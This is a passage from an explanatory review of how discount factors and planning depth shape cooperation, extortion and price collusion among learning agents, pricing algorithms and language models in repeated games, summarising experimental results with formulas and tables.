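An agent that looks one step ahead defects, because the reward is 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. An agent that looks two steps ahead cooperates now and plans to defect in the next round, but it repeats the same calculation each round and so never defects. Hutter's agent makes the same mistake when it keeps putting off collecting its reward. In this game, the postponement happens to keep both players cooperating.

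The extra step has a different effect if the partner's next move doesn't depend on the agent's current one. Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting twice gives 10 and cooperating first gives 8. Albarracin and colleagues measured how much the agent's last move changed its prediction of the partner's next one. The predicted chance of cooperation changed by 99 percentage points for tit-for-tat and by at most 8 for the other fixed strategies they tried.

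The planning agent also played with a one-step planner with the same λ. The two agents responded only weakly to each other's moves, and deeper planning made mutual cooperation slightly less common when λ was 0.4 or lower.

| Weight on partner's payoff (λ) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.4% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 15.0% | 14.1% |
| 0.4 | 52.9% | 47.8% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

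Albarracin and colleagues conclude that planning depth magnifies whatever consequences the agent's model of its partner predicts, and does not in itself favour cooperation or defection. They also warn of a common error in comparing planning depths. Their agents choose plans at random, with better plans more likely to be chosen. If a programmer divides each plan's total score by its length, the differences between plans shrink and the agent acts more randomly, which may be mistaken for an effect of foresight.

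In another experiment, all the agents learned to predict their partners. Pairs of selfish agents never cooperated, whereas pairs that also cared about their partners (λ = 0.6) cooperated in 95% of rounds. Albarracin and colleagues take this as evidence that prediction alone doesn't produce cooperation. But all the agents looked only one step ahead, and a selfish agent that does so has no reason to give up points now for a better response later, however well it predicts. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether selfish agents would cooperate if they planned further ahead.

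### When moves go wrong

In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) add a probability ε that each player's intended move flips, so a defection may be deliberate or a mistake. They compare an agent that keeps an estimate of its partner's intentions with one that treats every move as deliberate.

They derive how many defections such an agent should forgive in a window of h rounds, where h is also its planning depth. Let p be the agent's estimate of the chance that a cooperative partner still intends to cooperate in the next round. The chance that the partner's intentions stay cooperative through the whole window is then pʰ. The agent compares two explanations for the defections it sees, accidents by a cooperative partner and deliberate moves by a hostile one. It should blame accidents for at most

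k\* = ½ × (h + ln(pʰ/(1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε))

defections, rounded down. The table applies this formula with ε = 0.10 and p = 0.907, the value that Mahadew and Shock's agents had learned at that noise level after 500 rounds.

| Window (h) | Defections it can forgive | Chance that intentions stay cooperative throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1 | 91% |
| 3 rounds | 1 | 75% |
| 5 rounds | 2 | 61% |
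| 10 rounds | 4 | 38% |

A longer window lets the agent forgive more accidents, but cooperative intent is less likely to last throughout it. Mahadew and Shock argue that cooperation breaks down when the chance of it lasting falls below 50%, because hostility is then the more likely explanation for what happened in the window.

In the main experiment, two agents of this kind with h = 5 played each other for 5,000 rounds. Mutual cooperation collapsed between ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.15, falling to 25% at the higher noise level. The agents could forgive two defections at both levels, but the chance that intentions stayed cooperative for five rounds dropped from 61% to 26%. Each agent retaliated because it correctly inferred that the other had become hostile, and its retaliation gave the other a reason to stay hostile. Cooperation did not collapse in this way when the agents played against tit-for-tat,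 whose rule never changes.

This fits the theory at a depth of five, but Mahadew and Shock's tests of other depths fit it less well. With ε = 0.10 and infrequent updates to the agents' models, pairs scored 2.76 points per round at depths of 3, 5 and 10, where constant mutual cooperation would score 3. For the chance of lasting cooperation to stay above 50% over ten rounds, p would have to be at least 0.933, higher than the 0.907 they measured at depth 5. Either the deeper planners learned to trust each other more, or the threshold is less useful for predicting the effect of planning depth than it appears. How often the agents updated their models made a much larger difference. At depth 5 with the same noise, agents that updated every 5 rounds scored 1.93, while those that updated every 50 scored 2.76.

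Planning depth mattered against tit-for-tat. Without noise, one-step planners scored about 1.04 points per round, close to the score for constant mutual defection, while three-step planners scored about 2.96. This agrees with Albarracin and colleagues' result. But when one-step planners played each other, they scored up to 2.98, so they cooperated almost all the time.

A likely reason is that each agent learns one estimate of its partner's next move for when the agent itself cooperates and another for when it defects. Two identical agents often act alike, so each can learn that its partner usually cooperates when it does, even though neither agent's move causes the other's. An agent that acts on this correlation can cooperate without planning ahead. An agent with a planning depth of one may therefore cooperate, even in a game where defecting always earns a higher reward whatever its partner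 does.

Deeper planners also found a way to exploit a forgiving partner. Win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates only after matching moves, alternates between cooperating and defecting against an agent that always defects, so the defector gets 5 and 1 alternately. That averages 3 points per round, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so with these payoffs always defecting is better at every γ below 1. Mahadew and Shock's agents learned this pattern at every noise level above zero.

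### What separates the results

The studies vary different kinds of horizon and give their agents different reasons to wait.

| Experiment | Horizon varied | What comes later | Effect of a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues, Gathering | Discount factor | Apples while the rival is away | More defection |
| Leibo and colleagues, Wolfpack | Discount factor | A larger reward for hunting together | More defection |
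| Barfuss and colleagues, turn-taking game | Discount factor | A turn as the exploiter | Turn-taking, from some starting points |
| Zhao and colleagues | Discount factor | Cooperation and gains among neighbours | More cooperation |
| Albarracin and colleagues, tit-for-tat partner | Planning depth | The partner's reply | More cooperation |
| Albarracin and colleagues, weakly responsive partner | Planning depth | Little change in the partner's behaviour | Slightly less cooperation, or no clear change |
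| Mahadew and Shock, tit-for-tat partner | Planning depth | The partner's reply | More cooperation |

The results disagree mostly because attacking brings the delayed gain in some games and cooperating brings it in others. In Gathering, an attack loses apples now and gains more later, while against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating loses points now and regains them when the partner reciprocates. Patience favours whichever act has the delayed gain, as the rule γ ≥ c/(c+g) implies. Wolfpack is the exception, a reminder that γ can change how well an agent learns as well as what it is trained to maximise.

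The payoffs also allow more than one outcome, so starting behaviour and chance matter a lot. Garrido-Merchán notes that a learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem only if the other agents' behaviour stays fixed. When everyone is learning, an agent may learn to cooperate only after its partner has stopped behaving in the way that made cooperation worthwhile. He adds that noisy independent learners tend to settle on the safer equilibrium even if another would give everyone a higher payoff.

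In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, this can raise the discount factor that cooperation requires. Suppose an agent has to choose between grim trigger and always defecting, and its partner is equally likely to do either. Grim trigger has the higher expected return if

3 + γ ≥ 6 − 4γ,

or γ ≥ 0.6. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium at 0.5, but between 0.5 and 0.6 an agent this unsure of its partner does better to defect. If it thinks defection more likely, the threshold is higher still. Early experience therefore affects whether a patient agent cooperates, since it determines what the agent expects of others.

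Garrido-Merchán argues that a cooperation rate reflects the agents' memory and discount factor at least as much as their learning algorithm, and this applies to all of these experiments. Leibo and colleagues' agents could not have learned tit-for-tat at any discount factor, because their policies had no access to past moves. Mahadew and Shock's agents went from frequent defection to frequent cooperation when only the interval between updates changed. Measuring cooperation at a single discount factor can't separate these influences, and even comparing several values shows only how patience affects one kind of agent with one set of available strategies.

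## How patient agents exploit other learners and collude on prices

Cooperation was the desired outcome in the experiments described so far. But a far-sighted agent can get a partner to cooperate on unequal terms, and two sellers can cooperate at their customers' expense.

### Anticipating how a partner learns

Leibo and colleagues' agents treated the other player as a fixed part of the environment, although it was learning too. Researchers call such agents naive learners. An agent that accounts for its partner's learning can choose actions to influence what the partner learns, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) calls shaping.

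Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an early method of this kind, known as LOLA. Let θ¹ and θ² be the two agents' policy settings, such as how likely each is to cooperate after each outcome of the previous round. V¹ and V² are their expected discounted returns. A naive learner changes its settings in whatever direction raises its own return, given its partner's current policy. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take one such step, Δθ² = η∇₂V², and tries to maximise V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its return after that step. Its update is approximately

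θ¹ ← θ¹ + α∇₁V¹ + αη(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V²,

where α and η are the two agents' step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the rates of change with respect to θ¹ and θ². The term α∇₁V¹ is the naive learner's update. The last term multiplies two things, how much the agent gains when its partner's policy changes and how the agent's own policy affects the direction of that change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains when its partner cooperates more, and the partner learns to cooperate more if the agent rewards cooperation. The last term therefore pushes the agent towards strategies like tit-for-tat.

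Foerster and colleagues gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting a cooperator and −3 for being exploited. The discount factor was γ = 0.96, well above the 1/2 needed for cooperation with these payoffs. Two naive learners still ended up defecting and averaged −1.99 per round, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.04. Both kinds of agent were equally patient within the game and differed only in that LOLA agents looked one learning step ahead.

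The original LOLA agents can read their partner's policy settings. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to infer these settings from the partner's behaviour. In their Coin Game, an agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2 points. When LOLA agents could read the settings, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour, compared with about 60% when they had to infer them. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

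### Planning across a hundred games

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) extended the look-ahead from one learning step to many. Its method, M-FOS, treats the partner's whole learning process as a meta-game in which each step is one complete repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After each step, the partner updates its policy as usual, and M-FOS chooses its own next policy based on both players' policies. M-FOS learns to maximise its total reward over 100 of these repeated games, so its optimisation horizon includes the effects of its play on what the partner learns.

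The table gives average payoffs per round. The first three rows are Foerster and colleagues' results and the last two are Lu and colleagues'.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

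A naive learner does worse than a LOLA agent when the two play each other, but better than it would against another naive learner. It does worse against M-FOS than it would if both sides always defected. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperates, then alternates between exploiting it and defecting outright. The naive learner changes its policy only a little after each game, so it keeps cooperating for a while after cooperation has stopped benefiting it.

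Foerster and colleagues suggested that LOLA might be hard to exploit. An agent that anticipated LOLA's own update, instead of a naive learner's, scored −1.17 against LOLA's −1.14. M-FOS did exploit LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best-performing policies. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the two sides scored about −1 each.

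Two M-FOS agents cooperated after each had trained with naive learners that were gradually replaced by other M-FOS agents. Shaping does not always lead to cooperation. Lu and colleagues also tested Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight gains 1 point if the other swerves, but if both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA agents learned to go straight so that their partner would learn to swerve. This worked against naive learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 points each. According to *COLA* (2022), LOLA agents assume that their partner is a naive learner that will not shape them in return, which is false when both are LOLA agents.

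Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, object that even methods like these look only a limited distance ahead. Their algorithm, FURTHER, aims at the average reward per step over an unlimited future,

ρ = lim (1/T) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] as T → ∞.

This average depends only on how the agents behave once their learning has settled. In principle, any temporary loss is therefore worthwhile if it permanently changes the partner's behaviour in the agent's favour, although the practical algorithm also gives some weight to rewards along the way. Zewe (2022) reports in *A far-sighted approach to machine learning* that FURTHER agents won more often than agents using other methods in simulated sumo fights and in battles between teams of 25. One side's win is the other's loss in such contests, so these results show that long-run influence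 helps the agent that has it but provide little evidence about cooperation.

### How extortion works

Lu and colleagues call M-FOS the first learning algorithm to discover a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can enforce a fixed relationship between the two players' scores, whatever its partner does. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extortionate strategy enforces

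s₁ − 1 = χ(s₂ − 1),

where s₁ is the extortioner's average score per round, s₂ is its partner's, and χ is greater than 1. The 1 is what each gets from mutual defection. If χ = 3, every point the partner gains above that level brings the extortioner three. The partner still does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 per round, while the extortioner gets 3.73.

One strategy that does this starts by defecting and always defects after its partner defects. It cooperates with probability 9/(13δ) after mutual cooperation and 7/(13δ) after it defects while its partner cooperates, where δ is the continuation probability. At δ = 0.9, these probabilities are 77% and 60%. The partner keeps cooperating despite frequent exploitation because defecting would end the cooperation it still gets.

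The extortioner can reward its partner only in later rounds. As those rounds become less likely, it has to reward cooperation more reliably to keep the same hold on its partner. At δ = 9/13, or about 0.69, it already has to cooperate every time after mutual cooperation. Below that, the formula calls for a probability above 100%, and no strategy that remembers only one round can enforce χ = 3. For other values of χ, the requirement is

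δ ≥ (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1).

| Extortion factor (χ) | Extortioner's score | Score of a partner that always cooperates | Lowest continuation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.56 |

Harsher extortion works at lower continuation probabilities because it gives the partner less. The minimum probability falls towards 1/2 as χ increases but never reaches it. Grim trigger can sustain mutual cooperation at 1/2 or above, so any continuation probability high enough for extortion is also high enough for fair cooperation.

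Extortion also requires a partner that cares about later rounds. A myopic partner always defects, so both players earn 1 point per round. The myopic partner avoids extortion but earns less than a patient partner that gives in.

### When extortion gives way to cooperation

Two players that both use this strategy defect in every round. They can cooperate only if at least one of them changes its strategy. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied what happens when both keep learning. They first trained agents against naive learners. These agents learned to extort the naive learners, even if initially they always defected. When two of these agents then played each other, they became cooperative. Extortion rewards a partner for cooperating more, so each agent's strategy pushed the other towards cooperation.

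Agents that trained only with other learning-aware agents stayed stuck in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that such agents don't see their partners learn, so they don't discover that rewarding cooperation can change a partner's behaviour. In a mixed group, playing against naive learners moves an agent from defection towards extortion, and playing against other learning-aware agents moves it from extortion towards cooperation. The learning-aware agents in mixed groups learned to cooperate with each other but still extorted the naive learners, so a high level of cooperation between advanced agents doesn't show that they will treat simpler agents fairly.

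Looking further ahead can also undo cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues varied the number of learning steps that LOLA agents anticipate. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they anticipated a few steps, but with 20, each tried to extort the other and both scored poorly. LOLA simulates a partner that starts from the real partner's policy and then learns naively. The simulated partner still resembles the real one after a few steps but resembles a naive learner after many, so the agent learns to extort a partner it isn't facing. The discount factor within the game did not cause this. Adding more of the ordinary learning signal, which responds to the partner as it currently is, improved the scores.

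Meulemans and colleagues then tried a richer game, CleanUp-lite, in which two agents pick apples that grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Cleaning takes time away from picking, and either agent can also freeze the other for a while. Their learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more than a fair share of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods, because there were more apples and less freezing. When two learning-aware agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly.

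Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents don't need special mechanisms for shaping. They trained sequence models, networks that process the full history of an episode, on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen strategies. The agent wasn't told which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to work this out during the game and adjust its play.

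The agents learned to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the random opponents, or told the agents whom they were playing, the agents learned to defect. Weis and colleagues then tested how cooperation developed. An agent trained only against random opponents learned to identify an opponent's strategy and play the best response within a single episode. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it by exploiting the way it adapted. When two of these extorting agents trained against each other, they became cooperative.

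If both players reasoned backward from a known 100th round, they would have no reason to cooperate. Weis and colleagues say that small networks like theirs play a game of this length much as they would play an endless one. More capable agents might not. Weis and colleagues also suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in a similar way, since they too adapt to what they see in a conversation and train on varied behaviour. But this adaptability also made the frozen agent vulnerable to extortion. The experiments involved only two players in one simple game.

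### Sellers that learn to punish price cuts

Extortion harms the other player, but when two sellers cooperate to keep prices high, both benefit and their customers pay more. For the sellers, keeping prices high is cooperation, and undercutting a rival is defection.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing algorithms would learn this without instructions. They used Q-learners, which keep a table of the estimated return from each action in each situation. In the main experiment, two sellers offered similar products at a production cost of 1, and each chose among 15 prices in every period. Customers could buy either product or neither. The first seller's share of demand was

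q₁ = e^(4(2−p₁)) / (e^(4(2−p₁)) + e^(4(2−p₂)) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. Under this formula, called logit demand, a seller with a higher price loses customers gradually instead of all at once.

If each seller maximised only its current-period profit, given its rival's price, each would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per period. Their combined profit is highest at the monopoly price of about 1.92, where each earns 0.337. A seller can earn about 0.41 in one period by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price, so the incentives are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

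Each algorithm's only input was the two prices from the previous period. It chose prices at random at first, then gradually shifted to those with the highest estimated return. The discount factor was γ = 0.95, an effective horizon of about 20 periods. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, running 1,000 sessions for each. They measured profits on a scale from the competitive level (0%) to the monopoly level (100%). Average profits were between 70% and 90% on this scale, and 85% for the one combination they then examined more closely.

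High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to learn that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues tested this by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. For example, when both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. In over 95% of cases, the rival's response made the original cut unprofitable. The seller that cut first typically lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profits.

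The algorithms never learned grim trigger, which economic theory often uses to explain collusion. Calvano and colleagues explain that under that strategy, random exploration would soon have set off a lasting price war.

Profits also stayed high under conditions that make collusion harder. They rose 64% of the way to the monopoly level with three sellers and 56% with four. With two sellers, the figure fell only to 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's. The main practical limitation is that the algorithms typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, although their prices began to rise much earlier.

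### Removing patience or memory

The grim-trigger formula from the Prisoner's Dilemma also applies to sellers. Sustaining the monopoly price requires

γ ≥ (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223),

or about 0.4. In the simulations, the rise in profits shrank steadily as Calvano and colleagues lowered γ, from 85% at γ = 0.95 to 16% at γ = 0.35. Even that 16% may contain little collusion, because the algorithms could choose only from a fixed list of prices. Rounding the competitive price up to the next one on the list would by itself give about 12%.

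When Calvano and colleagues lowered γ further, profits rose slightly. They attribute the rise to a side effect of γ, which also changes how quickly new experience replaces old estimates. Profits fell when γ got very close to 1, where Q-learning is known to work poorly.

Removing the algorithms' memory of past prices had a similar effect to removing patience. A seller that can't remember its rival's price cut can't punish it, and profits were only slightly higher than rounding would explain. Together, the tests are good evidence that punishment sustained the high prices in this market, but they don't show that every pricing algorithm needs punishment to reach high prices.

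### High prices without threats

Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier, contrary result. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak simulated Q-learners that chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The learners produced less than they would have under competition, which raises prices, and they produced even less when they were myopic and had no memory. Calvano and colleagues suspect that these algorithms had failed to learn the best strategy. They argue that companies would soon abandon software that performed so poorly.

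*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reviews several other ways this can happen. Ibrahim Abada and coauthors found that algorithms that explored too little charged high prices, even though they retained too little information to threaten each other. Karsten Hansen and coauthors studied identical algorithms without randomness. Two such algorithms always try the same price at the same time, so neither observes what it would gain by undercutting the other. In Calvano and colleagues' market, for instance, each would earn 0.337 when both charged 1.92 and 0.223 when both charged 1.47, so even a myopic seller with only this experience would choose the higher price.

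Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza examined algorithms that update their estimate only for the price they have just charged. In some settings, the two sellers' experiments become correlated, which leads to high prices. An algorithm that also works out what each of the other prices would have earned avoids this particular problem. It can calculate those earnings if it sees its rival's price and knows how customers respond to prices.

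These explanations all rely on some defect in how the algorithms learn. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that high prices can arise even when both sellers pursue their own revenue competently and neither makes threats. One seller, the leader, adopts a no-regret algorithm, whose average revenue over time is at least about as high as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. The other, the follower, then looks for a pricing policy that does well against this algorithm.

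For example, suppose production costs nothing, no customer will pay more than 1, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. The follower ignores the leader's prices and charges 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. If the leader charges just under 0.4, it always sells and earns almost 0.4. If it charges just under 1, it sells half the time and earns almost 0.5 on average. A leader using a no-regret algorithm therefore learns to charge just under 1 almost all the time. The leader then earns about 0.5 per period, the follower earns 0.2, and customers pay about 0.7 on average in a market where competition should bring the price close to zero.

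The follower's prices never respond to the leader's, so they can't serve as a threat. But the follower does give up revenue in the short run, because once the leader is charging almost 1, the follower could undercut it slightly and take every sale. The leader would then learn to lower its price. The follower, like M-FOS, does better by considering what the other player will learn. The leader also benefits, unlike a naive learner facing M-FOS, and only the customers are worse off.

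Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the follower uses any policy that earns it at least as much revenue as random pricing, prices end up within a constant factor of the monopoly price. The factors they prove are small, but their numerical results suggest that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. They also show that a version of this arrangement is an equilibrium, so neither seller could gain by switching to another algorithm. They conclude that the definition of collusion may need to cover high prices that arise without threats. The result assumes two sellers and fixed total demand. Fixed demand makes high prices more attractive than they would be if customers could stop buying.

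### What shorter horizons can prevent

Each explanation implies a different remedy.

| Cause of high prices | Would a lower discount factor remove it? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers punish price cuts | Yes, if it is low enough | Prevent prices from depending on a rival's past prices |
| Sellers explore too little | No | More exploration |
| Identical sellers explore in step | No | Independent exploration |
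| Sellers learn only about prices they charge | No | Estimate what other prices would have earned |
| One seller optimises against another's learning | Only if it applies to the seller that optimises | Require stronger learning guarantees from both |

When a seller has no memory, the discount factor γ doesn't directly affect which price looks best. The seller faces the same situation next whatever price it charges, so it estimates the same later profits for every price. Lowering γ can change how fast the seller learns, but it can't correct a mistaken belief that high prices earn more.

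Where the threat of punishment sustains collusion, γ would have to be very low to prevent it. In Calvano and colleagues' market, collusion mostly disappeared at γ = 0.35, when a profit two periods away counts for only 12% of its value. For software that changes prices daily, this means nearly ignoring anything beyond the next day or two. By comparison, a company that discounts profits by 10% a year has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997. A seller with γ = 0.35 per day would also have little reason to keep prices low this week so that customers return next month.

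Limiting one seller's planning horizon may not protect customers if another seller plans ahead. In the example with prices of 0.4 and 1, the leader ends up charging almost the monopoly price even when it judges each price only by that period's revenue. The limit would have to apply to the follower, which accepts lower revenue now to influence what the leader learns.

Regulators could instead examine how well each algorithm's prices maximize its own immediate revenue. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues discuss two proposals of this kind, by Jason Hartline and coauthors and by Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner, based on a measure called swap regret. A seller has low swap regret if it could not have earned noticeably more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. The follower in the example fails this test because it would have earned far more by charging just under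 the leader's price instead of 1. If both sellers in a two-seller market have vanishing swap regret, average prices converge to the competitive level, but if only the leader does, prices can still end up close to the monopoly level.

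## How language models respond to the expected length of a game

Unlike the pricing algorithms and shaping agents, which learned while they played, language models usually finish training before a game experiment begins. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during the game. The experimenter describes the game in a prompt, including how long it will last or how much points earned later will count, and the model replies with a move.

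Telling a model that its discount factor is 0.1 doesn't change its optimisation horizon. It gives the model information that it can use, misread or ignore. Experiments that vary the stated discount factor test whether a model can work out what a patient or an impatient player would do, and whether it then acts that way. A model could do both perfectly and still pursue long-term goals of its own.

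Four studies from 2025 and 2026 vary the stated horizon, and they appear to disagree about whether it matters.

### Donations and gossip

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which a donor can give up 1 point so that a recipient gains 5. Nine agents took turns as donor and recipient. No pair met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor. After each round, the recipient posted a public message about the donor, ranging in tone from praise to harsh criticism, which later donors could read. With this gossip, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the discount factor γ is at least 1/5.

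Zhu and colleagues told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely and gave them a value of γ, but stopped each game after 36 rounds, by which time each agent had had four chances to donate. The table gives the share of donors that donated, averaged over five runs.

| Model (year) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) | 50% | 62% | 60% |
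| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking (2025) | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking (2025) | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 52% | 65% | 73% |

Most models cooperated more at higher discount factors. The effect was largest in the last four models, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models. Their average cooperation rate rose from 14% at γ = 0.1 to 85% at γ = 0.99, while the average for the other four rose from 50% to 87%. The two groups differed mainly at γ = 0.1, where an agent that donates gives up more than it can expect to get back.

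Some of the models' written explanations contain the relevant arithmetic. At γ = 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode put the value of cooperating at about 2 and that of defecting at about −0.33. The first figure is right. A donor loses 1 now, gains 5 on its next turn as recipient and so on, for a total of

(−1 + 5γ)/(1 − γ²),

which is 2 at γ = 0.5. The second figure assumes that the agent defects once and then keeps donating while nobody donates to it. An agent that stopped donating would get 0, which is still worse than cooperating. At γ = 0.1, the formula gives about −0.51, so defecting is better, and the model defected every time.

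### What the players know about the ending

Zhu and colleagues also ran the game with gossip after telling the agents that it would last exactly 36 rounds, a condition in which backward induction rules out cooperation. Six of the eight models donated at most 2% of the time. These included DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode, whose donation rate fell from 100% to 0%, and o4-mini, whose rate fell from 98% to 2%. GPT-4o mini still donated 96% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 54%. Weis and colleagues' small networks learned to cooperate over a fixed 100 rounds, but these larger models mostly defected when told which round was the last.

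Both versions of the game ran for 36 rounds, so the difference came from the description. If the prompt didn't mention the length, cooperation in round 36 isn't evidence of a reasoning error, because the model had no reason to think the game was about to end. A model that cooperates in the last round after the prompt has announced it is failing to maximise its own points. Readers therefore need to know what the prompt disclosed to interpret a cooperation rate.

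People also respond to more than the expected number of rounds. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave language models a Prisoner's Dilemma from a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó. In one version, the game continued after each round with probability δ. In the other, players knew the exact number of rounds, which matched the expected length of a game in the first version. The table gives the human cooperation rates.

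| Expected rounds | Random ending | Known number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% |

In games expected to last two or four rounds, people cooperated 16 to 17 percentage points more when they didn't know which round would be the last. Zheng and colleagues tested four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3) and two from 2025 (Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1). They report that the models also cooperated more when future rounds were possible, but followed such rules more rigidly than people and adapted less to changes in the game.

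### Changing the chance of another round

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict this. They compared arrangements meant to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, all from 2025, and GPT-4o from 2024. In one test they varied the continuation probability δ in a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. The agents either kept the same partner or met a new one each round and saw part of that partner's record. In the table, constant mutual defection would score 1 and constant mutual cooperation would score 2.

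| Arrangement | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner | 1.86 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| New partners, with their own past rounds | 1.54 | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' rounds too | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.41 |

With the same partner, the models scored about equally at every δ. With new partners, they scored highest at the lowest δ, although a lower chance of future rounds should weaken the incentive to cooperate.

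The theory predicts the first of these results. With these payoffs, grim trigger and tit-for-tat both sustain cooperation when δ is at least 1/2. The agents saw only the last three rounds, but even a three-round punishment deters defection if δ is above about 0.54. All three tested values are higher, so a player that calculated correctly would have no reason to behave differently across them. The same models did respond to whether there was any future at all. In a single game, where δ is effectively 0, they averaged only 1.10.

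The scoring may explain part of the result with new partners. Tewolde and colleagues ran games for 15 rounds instead of ending them at random, and weighted each round's payoff by the chance that the game would have lasted that long. The first round therefore makes up about 30% of the score at δ = 0.7 but only about 13% at δ = 0.9. The models were more cooperative towards partners with no history than towards partners that had just cooperated, which suggests that cooperation declined after the first round. If agents earned 2 points in the first round and 1.3 in every later round at both values of δ, they would score 1.51 at δ = 0.7 and 1.39 at δ = 0.9. That difference is more than half as large as the one in the table's second row. Round-by-round results for each δ would show how much of the difference remains after accounting for the scoring.

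The individual scores are also noisy. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.76, 1.13 and 1.32 at the three values of δ in the second arrangement, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.20, 1.54 and 1.16. In the third arrangement, the average doesn't fall steadily as δ rises. The results are therefore weak evidence that language models cooperate more when they expect fewer rounds.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested a wider range. They told models that a Prisoner's Dilemma had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With their payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, only a δ of 0.25 is too low to sustain mutual cooperation.

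The tournaments that varied this probability began with two copies each of ten fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and two language models. In each of five phases, every agent played every other agent, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. The weaker pair of models was GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024), and the stronger pair was GPT-4o mini (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). Only the stronger pair played when the probability was 75%.

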